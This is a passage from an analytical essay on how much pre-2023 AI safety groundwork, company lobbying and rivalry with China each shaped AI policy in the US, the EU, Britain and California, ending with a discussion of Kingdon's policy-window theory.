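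Regulatory markets did little better. In 2019, Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, also among the 2020 authors, suggested that governments set the results they want, such as a level of safety, and let private regulators compete to design the detailed oversight. The AI Act lets private bodies help check some high-risk systems, but only against rules that the EU and standards bodies write, which is a much older arrangement.

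It's hard to say why these two proposals weren't used, but both deal with problems that ministers weren't facing in 2023. No AI company had windfall profits to share, and a government that wants to act within months is unlikely to start by creating a new industry of regulators. Either idea might still be used later, which would make the work early rather than wasted, but both count as misses in a hit rate for 2023–2024.

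There may also be fewer unused proposals than expected, because few people had written any in a form that governments could use. None of the ten recommendations names an agency, a deadline or a penalty. The order gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies and lists what the reports must contain. Even when an idea from 2020 succeeded, somebody had to turn it into legal text later. This fits some insiders' complaint that the community had too little to ask for.

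### Measures the community had hardly prepared

Governments also adopted many measures that owed little to the AI safety community. Labels for AI-generated content are the clearest example. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) lists them among the July commitments, and the order has a subsection on them, but none of the ten recommendations mentions them. The pause letter asked for watermarks in March 2023, but China had already signed its rules on deepfakes by then.

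The order also made each federal agency appoint a chief AI officer. This built partly on a December 2020 executive order about the government's own use of AI, and large bureaucracies usually take this kind of step when a new technology arrives. The order also told the Labor Department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work, and it told housing officials to issue guidance on software that screens tenants. Both instructions drew on earlier work by people concerned with workers' rights and civil rights, and had nothing to do with worries about extinction.

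Most of the order's instructions have no counterpart among the ten recommendations. Governments took up about half of the list's recommendations, but the list accounts for only a small part of what governments did. The two hit rates for this list therefore differ in the opposite direction from those in the invented example. The list could be cited as evidence either for or against the value of the groundwork.

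### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Five matches out of ten is less impressive because many other people had thought of the same things. Brundage and colleagues credit at least three earlier publications with the proposal to give academics more computing power, including one by John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Congress then created a task force on the subject through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and Biden's order cites that task force's recommendations as the basis for its pilot. The pilot would probably have gone ahead without the 2020 report.

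Groups with different worries can also want the same policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) urged people concerned with present-day harms and people concerned with long-term risks to make an "incompletely theorised agreement", a legal term for settling on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Audits suit both camps, since an auditor can look for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities. When a government then orders audits, readers can't tell from the text of the order which camp persuaded it, or whether either did.

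A sensible official would think of some of the recommendations without reading them. The 2020 report draws on the flight recorders in aircraft, the auditing of banks, and the software companies that pay outsiders to report bugs. A civil servant with no knowledge of AI safety could have drawn on the same precedents, as China's regulators may have done when they required red teaming. The AI Act's logging rule was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, so the 2023 surge can't explain why it matches a recommendation in the report.

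The report could also have influenced policy through the companies. When it came out, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. By 2023 the leading labs had their own red teams, and a government that asked them for promises would naturally hear about practices they already had.

Red teaming is the only match where similar wording gives more specific evidence of borrowing. The 2020 report defines a red team exercise as a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", "often performed by dedicated 'red teams'". Biden's order defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'". Two writers are unlikely to have arrived at that wording separately. Unless both borrowed from an older text, somebody who worked on the order had probably read the report or something based on it. Four of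 the report's authors were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose staff later moved into the White House and could have brought the definition with them. This is good evidence that work done before the surge reached the order. But that work supplied a definition of a practice that security experts had used for years, and the White House could have required the tests without it.

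A comparison list would help in judging the other matches. A researcher could take ten recommendations from people with no link to the AI safety community, such as a consumer group or an aviation regulator writing about AI in 2020, and score them by the same rule. If that list also scored five out of ten, the 2020 report's score would be no evidence of special influence. If it scored only one or two, the report's matches would be some evidence of it.

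## How much was due to AI companies and geopolitics?

Even if the AI safety community's proposals did much better than a comparison list, the community's work might not be the reason. AI companies asked governments for some of the same measures in 2023, and governments were also trying to keep up with rival states. All of these pressures grew after ChatGPT's release, so almost any policy from late 2023 came after all of them.

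### Why company influence is hard to separate out

A rough causal picture, with arrows running from causes to effects, looks like this:

- AI progress → groundwork, company lobbying, rivalry between states, and policy
- Groundwork → policy
- Groundwork → companies → policy
- Companies → groundwork
- Rivalry between states → policy
- Rivalry between states → companies → policy

Companies are a confounder because they affected both the groundwork and the policy. For example, staff at OpenAI and Google helped write the 2020 report with the ten recommendations, and both companies were lobbying governments when some of those recommendations became policy. Researchers usually control for a confounder, which here would mean comparing only governments on which companies had equal influence.

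But companies are also a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. The AI safety community had ties to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in their early days, and safety researchers took jobs there. Tanglis and O'Grady note in *Generative Influence* that the heads of all three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When these companies told ministers that AI could be dangerous, they were probably passing on some of the groundwork.

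Controlling for company influence removes this part of the effect. In an invented example, a government exposed to a lot of groundwork scores 5 points higher on AI policy than a government exposed to none:

| Source of the 5-point lead | Points |
|---|---|
| Advice that safety researchers gave officials directly | 1 |
| Company support that the groundwork created | 2 |
| Company support that would have existed anyway | 2 |

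The true effect of the groundwork is 3 points. A simple comparison gives 5 because it includes the effect of company support that the groundwork didn't create. Comparing only governments with equal company support gives 1 because that excludes the effect of all company support, including the support the groundwork created.

The usual remedy is to control for company influence from before the groundwork began. This hardly works for the most important labs, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, after the groundwork had begun.

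The effect through companies could also be negative. The community may have helped create OpenAI, which later lobbied against rules on its own models. In the example, if the groundwork's 2 points of company support become −2, the true effect falls from 3 to −1. Under the narrower counterfactual, which keeps the companies and removes only the community's policy work, the community gets neither credit nor blame for founding them. But anyone who counts Anthropic's support for regulation as a success of the groundwork should also count OpenAI's opposition as a harm.

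### Where companies and safety advocates agreed

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licences, according to TIME's summary of the hearing, published with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). RAND's Jeff Alstott was circulating his own licensing plan at the time. The head of the best-known AI company and a well-connected think-tank official both wanted a binding rule and neither got it, so it's hard to believe that either of them controlled Washington's AI policy.

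Altman's critics suspected him of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. A large company can get a licence more easily than a small one. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts about capture in 17 interviews in early 2024. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts discussed in only three interviews how companies use regulation against competitors. One of these experts thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

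Most of the experts were more afraid that industry would get weak rules, or none. Most also thought that industry had not captured American policy so far. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, which was involved in these events. But the interviews make it less likely that companies wanted strict rules to keep rivals out.

The case for company influence is strongest for the voluntary commitments of July 2023. Any of the seven companies could have refused, so the final text contains only what all of them were willing to promise. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that large companies may like their existing practices to become rules, because their competitors then have to meet the same standard. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence, and some worried that voluntary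 promises would set the agenda for later regulation.

But earlier groundwork may have shaped those existing practices. Suppose a safety researcher joined a lab in 2020 and wrote its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities, and three years later the company offered that policy to the White House as a promise. A historian could correctly credit the promise to either the company or the groundwork. To separate the two, the historian would need to know whether the company would have tested its models without that groundwork, perhaps to avoid embarrassing headlines.

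### Where they disagreed

Cases of disagreement are more informative, because the outcome can reveal whose wishes carried more weight. The EU AI Act provides several of them.

OpenAI began lobbying on the Act before it released ChatGPT. Perrigo obtained records showing that three OpenAI staff, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, met European Commission officials in June 2022. In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. It also opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work.

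The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left that amendment out. It gave foundation models a shorter list of duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

This is quite good evidence of influence, since OpenAI made a dated request and a matching change followed. But Google and Microsoft wanted the same thing, and some politicians had their own objections. When the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed in March 2023 to class systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, the German conservative Axel Voss replied that this would cover many activities that weren't risky at all. The Parliament might have dropped the idea without hearing from OpenAI.

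OpenAI's paper was advance preparation, and larger companies had started much earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes big technology companies lobbying the Commission while it was first drafting the Act. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported the group's count of at least 565 meetings about the Act between business interests and members of the European Parliament, over a period mostly before the surge. If advance preparation works, it worked for the companies too, so a test that looks only at the safety community's groundwork will miss the effect of theirs.

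By October 2023, negotiators on the EU's AI Act were discussing a top tier of rules for the most capable models, with checks by outside experts. Microsoft and Google disagreed about it. Microsoft asked for the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, in a position paper dated four days before the press reported the plan and obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

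Microsoft's request makes it harder to credit the tier to groundwork alone. The tier is the part of the Act that would most likely have been missing without the AI safety community, but it also suited Microsoft, which wanted less powerful models left alone. The community's arguments are the best explanation for the extra duties on the strongest models, though company lobbying may explain why there are so few duties for most others.

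The most serious resistance came from governments. At a meeting on 10 November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing. France, Germany and Italy then wrote a joint paper, which Rinke reported in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The three governments wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of "un-tested norms", and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself.

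Microsoft had made almost the same argument to the Commission in March, and OpenAI had made it before releasing ChatGPT. But the idea of regulating uses rather than technology had been in the Act since the first draft, so the similar wording is weak evidence of copying.

The governments' economic interests are a better clue. Fortune (2023) pointed to Germany's support for its own AI company, Aleph Alpha, and to lobbying by Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had helped found the start-up Mistral. Kraus points out that France had itself proposed rules for general-purpose models in May 2022. Emmanuel Macron was president both times, and the AI safety community was still around. The big change in between was that France now had a promising AI company, Mistral, which raised €105 million within weeks of its launch in 2023.

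Even so, the EU's three largest economies did not get what they wanted. IAPP reported that under the provisional terms in early December, the Commission would keep a list of models that pose a systemic risk, and the final Act kept the systemic-risk tier. This is evidence against the idea that companies and their home governments controlled the result, but it doesn't show that safety advocates did, because the Parliament and a broad coalition of campaigners also defended the Act. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes safety advocates joining that coalition at the last minute to save the whole bill.

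In California the sides were clearer. The Signal (2024), a current-affairs newsletter, reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments, and after legislators made many of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. This matched Altman's testimony fifteen months earlier, but it was also convenient, since Congress wasn't close to passing any such rules.

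The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, and the legislature passed it over the objections of three of the most powerful companies in the state. Its passage and Newsom's subsequent veto are the best evidence from the surge that safety advocates could get a bill through the legislature without industry support but couldn't get it enacted. Companies weren't the only opponents, though. Leicht also mentions smaller firms and academics who favour open-source AI, most of whom kept opposing the bill after its supporters made substantial concessions.

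AI companies mostly sided with safety advocates on general warnings, voluntary promises and hypothetical rules, but mostly opposed specific binding rules once these were close to passing. Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is the main exception. TIME (2024) described a similar gap between public and private positions, with companies tending to argue for voluntary or permissive rules in private.

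### What the lobbying counts can and can't settle

Public registers show how much more contact industry had with officials than anybody else did:

| What the count covers, in 2023 | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered by mid-October | 277 | 67% |
| Meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials | 97 | 87% |
| Lobbyists hired to work on AI at the US federal level | 3,410 | 85% |

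The European figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying but took its counts from official records. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave a lower share for the Commission, 77%, perhaps because that figure covers the full year. OpenAI had seven meetings with members of the Parliament, and all civil society groups combined had about one meeting in ten.

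The American figure comes from Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, which counts a lobbyist once for each client. The number of individual lobbyists was 2,136. Lobbying on AI was roughly level from 2019 to 2022, then more than doubled in a year. By Public Citizen's later count, the number of lobbyists had grown to more than 3,500 in 2025.

These numbers make it hard to believe that the AI safety community won by outnumbering other groups. They are much less useful for showing what industry achieved. Only a fifth of the American lobbyists worked for technology companies, and Intuit, which makes tax software, hired more lobbyists than Microsoft did. The count also includes lobbying on subjects such as self-driving cars, and very little of the lobbying concerned whether an AI might deceive its operators.

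Policy also caused some of the lobbying. The number of lobbyists who approached the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, and Public Citizen links part of the rise to Biden's order, issued that quarter. In Brussels, the busiest month for lobbying meetings was March, when the Parliament's negotiators proposed strict rules for systems like ChatGPT. A researcher who saw lobbying and policymaking increase together could easily mistake which caused which.

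ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that some lobbyists and members of Congress said the industry's campaign had worked, and pointed to the lack of any federal law. This evidence has the same weakness as the safety community's claims about its own success. Lobbyists gain from appearing effective, and Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects whether or not anyone lobbies against them.

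Research on how companies influence officials has a similar problem. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for techniques of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The list is useful, but a company can use a technique without changing anything.

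*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence. The paper also cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An official who quotes a letter from a company or a think tank may therefore only be recording that someone read it.

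### What rivalry with China produced without ChatGPT

On 7 October 2022, 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The department said it wanted to keep them out of military programmes and surveillance. Hardly anyone outside the industry was thinking about chatbots then, so the controls give a rough idea of what rivalry between states could produce without the surge.

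Geopolitical rivalry produced the chip controls, a strict, binding rule that cost American chip makers a lot of sales but placed no duties on American companies that build AI models. If rivalry had also been the main cause of the 2023 policies, we would expect them to resemble the chip controls, with restrictions on foreigners and freedom or help for companies at home.

Parts of Biden's order do seem motivated by a wish to beat China. The proposed rules on foreign customers of cloud companies would cover a gap in the chip controls, since a Chinese company that can't buy the chips might rent them. The reporting duties for American developers fit this explanation less well, though the government based them on a defence production law, and security officials may want to know what their own country's models can do. Tests for whether a model can evade human control are even harder to explain this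 way.

The chip controls of October 2022 do not isolate the effect of rivalry, because former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology were already working in the White House and get part of the credit for them. Rivalry and groundwork therefore operated together, without the surge. This is encouraging for advocates of preparation, because it suggests that prepared people can sometimes get strong measures without a policy window if the government already wants something similar.

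Like the companies, rivalry with China may have been one of the ways the groundwork affected policy. People who persuaded officials that AI would become extremely powerful gave them a reason to regulate it, but also a reason to fear that China would build it first. The groundwork may therefore have helped speed up the race that many in the community wanted to slow down.

Companies and governments then used rivalry as an argument against regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulation to win an "AI arms race" with China. France, Germany and Italy likewise argued in their paper that European companies needed room to compete in a global race. Kraus found that American searches for "AI race" rose significantly after ChatGPT's release, so the surge probably also strengthened the rivalry.

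### Britain, the G7 and the change of president

Britain's main geopolitical motive was to be the country that brought other countries together on AI. It had left the EU and couldn't match American or Chinese spending on AI, but it had Google DeepMind and good relations with Washington. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 and announced the summit two weeks later. He then told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

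The prime minister's desire for prestige explains why Britain held a summit better than it explains the summit's subject, because he could have sought prestige by inviting everybody to discuss AI in medicine. His meeting with the three company heads might explain the subject, but they signed the extinction statement six days later, so the companies' influence is again hard to separate from the effect of the groundwork. Leicht observes that the Labour government elected in 2024 seemed mostly to uphold the Conservatives' commitments on AI safety, which suggests the policy was more than one politician's bid for attention.

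In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI. The G7 would probably have discussed it anyway, since its members try to coordinate on most new technologies. The content of the resulting code of conduct is more revealing, because it encourages developers to test whether their models pose biological threats or can copy themselves, concerns the AI safety community had raised for years.

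Ben Buchanan, then Biden's AI adviser, said the code that the G7 governments recommended in autumn 2023 was "built heavily upon" the commitments seven companies had made to the White House that July. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the code drew heavily on terms the companies had already accepted, and the two shouldn't count as separate successes for anybody.

The change of US administration in January 2025 provides another comparison. The AI safety community still had its research, its organisations and most of its people, but the new president revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. The US mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission objecting to its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that large technology companies were also trying to weaken the code. Groundwork was not enough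 to protect these policies from a hostile government.

The comparison can't show who was responsible for the policies, because a president can cancel an order in a day regardless of who wrote it. Trump was also not the only cause of the retreat from AI safety. France had changed sides in 2023 and was planning its summit on AI's opportunities before he won the election. Kraus thinks industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable also contributed.

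### Which cause fits which outcome?

Geopolitics seems to best explain why governments held certain meetings and why some later backed away from regulation. Companies probably had the most influence over how binding the measures were, and they usually pushed for less binding ones. The evidence that groundwork mattered is strongest for the subjects that the tests and reports covered, as the comparisons between governments also suggested. These attributions are tentative, because each cause worked partly through the others and the records that could settle most of the cases are still closed.

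| Outcome | Best case for groundwork | Best case for companies | Best case for geopolitics | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology were in the White House | Weak: American chip makers lost sales | The controls were aimed at China's military | Commerce Department and White House drafts |
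| US voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Safety researchers had long worked on testing for dangerous capabilities | Companies promised only what they were willing to do | The White House could offer the text to allies as a model | Early drafts, with the companies' changes |
| Order 14110's rules on dual-use models | The definition of red-teaming closely follows the 2020 report; RAND made initial recommendations | The leading labs already ran similar tests | The reporting duties rest on a defence law | White House files, from 2030 |
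| Bletchley summit and British institute | The institute planned tests for loss of control | Sunak met three lab heads two weeks before announcing the summit | Britain wanted to lead an international effort | Government papers from April to June 2023 |
| G7 code of conduct | The code covers models that copy themselves | It drew on the companies' commitments | The G7 wanted a common position under Japan's presidency | Successive drafts, compared with the commitments |
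| EU tier for the most capable models | Safety advocates had sought rules on general-purpose AI since 2021 | Microsoft wanted the rules limited to these models | National ambitions explain the attempt to remove the rules | Negotiators' drafts from October to December 2023 |
| SB 1047 | The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm co-sponsored it, and it passed despite company opposition | Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it before the veto | Fear of losing to China made strict rules harder to defend | Newsom's correspondence and meeting records |
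| Revocation of Order 14110, January 2025 | Weak: advocates had failed to protect the order from party politics | Many companies preferred lighter rules | The new administration put competition with China first | Company requests to Trump's team before he took office |

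## Can the kinds of preparation be told apart?

Even if records that are still closed eventually show that groundwork mattered more than lobbying in some cases, they may not show which kind of groundwork mattered. Governments that had access to one kind usually had access to the others too, so the surge is little help to a funder with a fixed budget deciding whether to pay for draft bills, trained officials or better tests of AI models.

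### Six kinds

Groundwork falls into about six kinds if one sorts it by what it supplies when attention arrives.

| Kind | What it supplies when attention arrives | Example from before the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Written proposals | Wording or a design that officials can adopt | The definition of red teaming in the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues |
| People in or near government | Someone who understands the subject and can advise, draft or take a job | Jason Matheny and his former colleagues in the White House |
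| Working relationships | A phone call that somebody answers, or a company willing to cooperate | Safety researchers' contacts at the leading labs |
| Organisations | Staff, a payroll and a name that officials recognise | The Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Technical tests and data | A way to measure what a model can do | The MMLU exam |
| Public arguments | Reasons to think AI is dangerous, in words a minister can repeat | Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |

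Research has no row of its own because it reaches governments as an argument, a proposal or a test.

Money is an input to all six kinds of preparation rather than a seventh kind, because a grant helps a minister only through what it pays for. Counting both the grant and the adviser whose salary it covers would count the same help twice. Money also takes time to turn into anything useful. Britain's taskforce had £100 million, but Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce's hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to work for the government, partly because their pay elsewhere had risen sharply. This is some evidence that it helps to have people ready in advance.

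### Why they come bundled

Paul Christiano, a researcher who pioneered training language models on human feedback, supplied several kinds of preparation himself. He co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation arm, ARC Evals, assessed models for catastrophic risks. In 2023 he was on the first advisory board of Britain's taskforce, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), and ARC Evals was among its first partners. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names him among the influential researchers whom the American and British institutes recruited. A historian would struggle to separate the effects of his organisation, its tests, his contacts and his own expertise.

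Organisations also combined different kinds of preparation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology employed four of the 2020 report's authors, and some of its staff later left for the White House. The Future of Humanity Institute produced both arguments and people. *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, by a former researcher there, credits Toby Ord's *The Precipice* with getting people at the United Nations to think about existential risk. Open Philanthropy paid for fellows in Congress and for research and training at RAND.

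The community was also very small. The same researcher recalls an early project to test public messages about extreme risks, which made no progress because nobody was available to work on it. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation, but they got about a fifth of one junior person's time. When so few people do the work, the same ones end up writing, advising and recruiting.

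### Sixty-four combinations and five cases

If a government can have or lack each of the six kinds of preparation, there are 64 possible combinations. The surge offers about five main cases: Biden's executive order, the British institute, the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and China's rules on generative AI. The G7's code of conduct hardly counts as a sixth, since it probably drew on the American company commitments. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which classifies AI regulation around the world, also uses five early movers, though its list includes Canada.

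The simplest equation for estimating separate effects would be:

Score = baseline + b₁·Proposals + b₂·People + b₃·Relationships + b₄·Organisations + b₅·Tests + b₆·Arguments + error

Each kind of preparation is 1 if the government had it and 0 if it didn't, and each b is the number of points that kind adds to the policy score. The baseline is the score of a government with none of them. Estimating these seven unknowns requires at least seven cases, and the kinds have to vary independently across them. Judging the size of the error requires more than seven. If pairs of kinds can have a joint effect, the 15 possible pairs bring the number of unknowns to 22. Allowing for every possible joint effect brings it to 64.

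Bundling is a worse problem than the shortage of cases. Suppose every government with trained people also had good tests, and these governments scored 6 points higher than those with neither. People and tests together would then add 6 points, but people alone might add 6, or 3, or even 8 if the tests lowered the score by 2. Twenty more governments with both or neither wouldn't narrow this down, but one with good tests and no trained people might.

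Political scientists call this problem "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. *The Comparative Method* (Collier, 1993) reviews the remedies that Arend Lijphart proposed in 1971. A researcher can look for more cases, compare cases that match on almost everything except the factor of interest, or reduce the number of factors by merging some or using a theory that needs fewer.

Looking for more cases doesn't help much, because measures from one government aren't independent. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues report about 150 AI-related bills in the Congress of 2023–24, but nearly all failed for overlapping reasons. Matching the five cases is also difficult, because they differ in much besides groundwork. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* sorts its early movers by six features of their rules and legal systems. One is how mature a country's digital law already was, which could easily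 affect how fast a government regulates AI. Using a theory to reduce the number of factors is more promising.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known theory of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book examined how the American federal government takes up issues. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes the theory's three streams, which run largely separately. In the problem stream, officials notice some problems and ignore many others. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream covers whether policymakers have the motive and opportunity to act, which can depend on elections, interest groups and the national mood. Major change requires all three streams to meet during a short window, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

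In this theory, early preparation matters because attention can move to a new problem within days, while a serious proposal usually takes years to develop. Specialists circulate it, object to it and revise it until it seems workable, affordable and acceptable to the politicians whose votes it needs. There isn't time for this once the window has opened, so in Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who attach a waiting solution to a newly noticed problem.

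The six kinds fit this scheme fairly well, though not one to one. Public arguments help define the problem. Written proposals belong to the policy stream, as do most tests, although a test that shows a model doing something dangerous also affects how people see the problem. People and relationships help join the streams, and organisations keep the work going between windows. Groundwork has less influence over politics. For example, Biden's wish to move faster than the government had on social media and Rishi Sunak's wish to host the world's first AI safety summit were mostly beyond the community's control.

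Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, the groundwork may have helped keep extreme risks on the agenda in 2023 by giving ministers something to do about them. The groundwork would then have partly caused the attention, which is another reason not to treat that attention purely as an outside shock.

### Inputs that work only together

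If Kingdon is right, the kinds of preparation are complements, so each is worth more when the others are present and, in the extreme case, worth nothing without them.

A trial described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) comes close to this extreme. Britain's institute and Anthropic wanted to evaluate a model without exposing sensitive information. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied the evaluation code and a set of biology questions with answers. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, put the model and the questions in a secure enclave, which certified that it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation then took less than two hours. It required a test and a working relationship with a company that would provide the model.

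Suppose a finished evaluation is worth 10 points:

| | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **No access to the model** | 0 | 0 |
| **Access to the model** | 0 | 10 |

Removing either the test or the access eliminates all 10 points. Each input therefore seems responsible for 10 points, which makes 20 in total, twice what the two achieved together. Splitting the credit evenly would give each 5 points, but that would understate the loss from removing either one.

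An equation with a separate effect for each input and no joint effect makes this mistake automatically. When fitted to the four scores in the table, the equation starts from a baseline of −2.5 and adds 5 points for each input. It predicts that a government with neither input would gain 5 points by developing a test, but that government would gain nothing until a company gave it access.

Draft proposals and trained people are complements, so it makes more sense to ask which was missing than what share of the 2023 policies came from each. Adding the missing one does the most good. Participants disagree about which it was. The lab employee's regret in 2023 about too few "huge asks" suggests a shortage of proposals. In the 2026 post *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm thinks that the proposals exist and that positioning is missing, such as long relationships with the legislative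 staff who do the drafting. Both could be right, because several organisations had produced draft legislation by 2026.

### How far to believe the theory

Summaries of Kingdon differ on how many of his three streams must come together. Cairney and Zahariadis say all three must. The Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* says at least two must, and that linking all three makes success much more likely. If two streams can be enough, one kind of groundwork can sometimes stand in for another.

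The surge offers a little support for the looser reading. RAND's Jeff Alstott was circulating a detailed licensing plan less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so well-placed people can produce text quickly even if none was ready (though his plan never became law). It's harder for text to replace people, because text goes out of date and people who follow the technology have to update it. Leicht's *A Moving Target* argues that the EU AI Act's drafters repeatedly wrote rules for the technology of the day, which soon changed. It also says that the computing thresholds in SB 1047 would have been a poor way to identify the most advanced models a year later.

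The theory also has a serious weakness because it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Whether a bill passes or fails, someone can say that the streams met or that the politics weren't right. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, but they report a long-standing complaint that such studies don't define or measure its concepts consistently. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, agrees that most scholars apply it superficially. The theory is a good reason to doubt that each kind of preparation has a separate share, but it doesn't prove that the kinds are complements.

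Funders who believe the theory make it harder to test. The Harvard Family Research Project describes how the Packard Foundation, which wanted good preschools for all three- and four-year-olds in California, deliberately paid for work on problems, proposals and politics at once. That is sensible if each kind of work makes the others more effective, but a funder who always pays for all three can't find out what two would have achieved.

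### What the contrasts suggest

The main cases still differ in useful ways, even though none of them isolates a single kind.

Britain got a working institution quickly without passing a law. Within 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce had assembled researchers with a combined 50 years of experience at the frontier of AI. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from groups in or close to the AI safety community, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Leading companies had promised deep access to their models. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, according to its chair's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024). This required people who already knew how to evaluate models and companies willing to cooperate, but hardly any legislative text. Britain could perhaps have hired from DeepMind alone, but those researchers would probably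 have known less about testing for loss of control.

The lack of a statute later proved a drawback. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give the institute a model before release. Britain had passed no law to change this by early 2026. People and relationships were enough to start an institute, but they did not give it powers over an unwilling company.

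The EU already had a bill in progress. Odelberg (2024), in *Understanding the Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describes two years of workshops, hearings and debates that involved thousands of people and organisations. That made the Act slow, but it let anyone who wanted rules on models like GPT-4 seek an amendment instead of a new law. Cairney and Zahariadis describe American advocates similarly attaching favourite proposals to bills already moving. The contrast with Britain suggests that prepared text matters most when the goal is a binding law. But the Commission wrote the bill, so the AI safety community can take credit for only some of the later additions, and the EU might have regulated these models eventually without a bill in progress.

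SB 1047 had a detailed text and an experienced sponsor, and still failed against organised opposition. This is weak evidence that text is worth little without political support, because the bill passed the legislature and could easily have become law if Governor Newsom had decided differently. Its successor, SB 53, is an unusually close match, with the same senator, state and governor. It required less, and Newsom signed it. A proposal's requirements may therefore matter more than how thoroughly it was prepared, although a year of further argument and Trump's revocation of Biden's order may also have changed Newsom's mind.

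Biden's order drew on executive power, so officials and their outside advisers could put ideas into effect without waiting for Congress. *The U.S. Plans to 'Lead the Way' on Global AI Policy* (Raul and Mushka, 2024) calls the order's timetable for government action aggressive. The drawback of using executive power was that the next president could cancel the order without Congress.

Lack of a statute can't be the whole explanation, because the American institute had no statute of its own either and still outlasted the order, though under new names and with a narrower mission. The British institute survived a change of governing party. Leicht argues that new institutions provoke much less organised resistance than binding rules do, which would explain why both lasted. A new government may also find a testing body useful. Two institutes are too few to show that organisations generally last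 longer than orders.

### Three groups

Following Lijphart's advice to merge factors, the six kinds reduce to three groups: text, capacity and arguments. Capacity combines people, relationships, organisations and tests, which the surge gives no good way to separate. A rough coding of the five cases looks like this:

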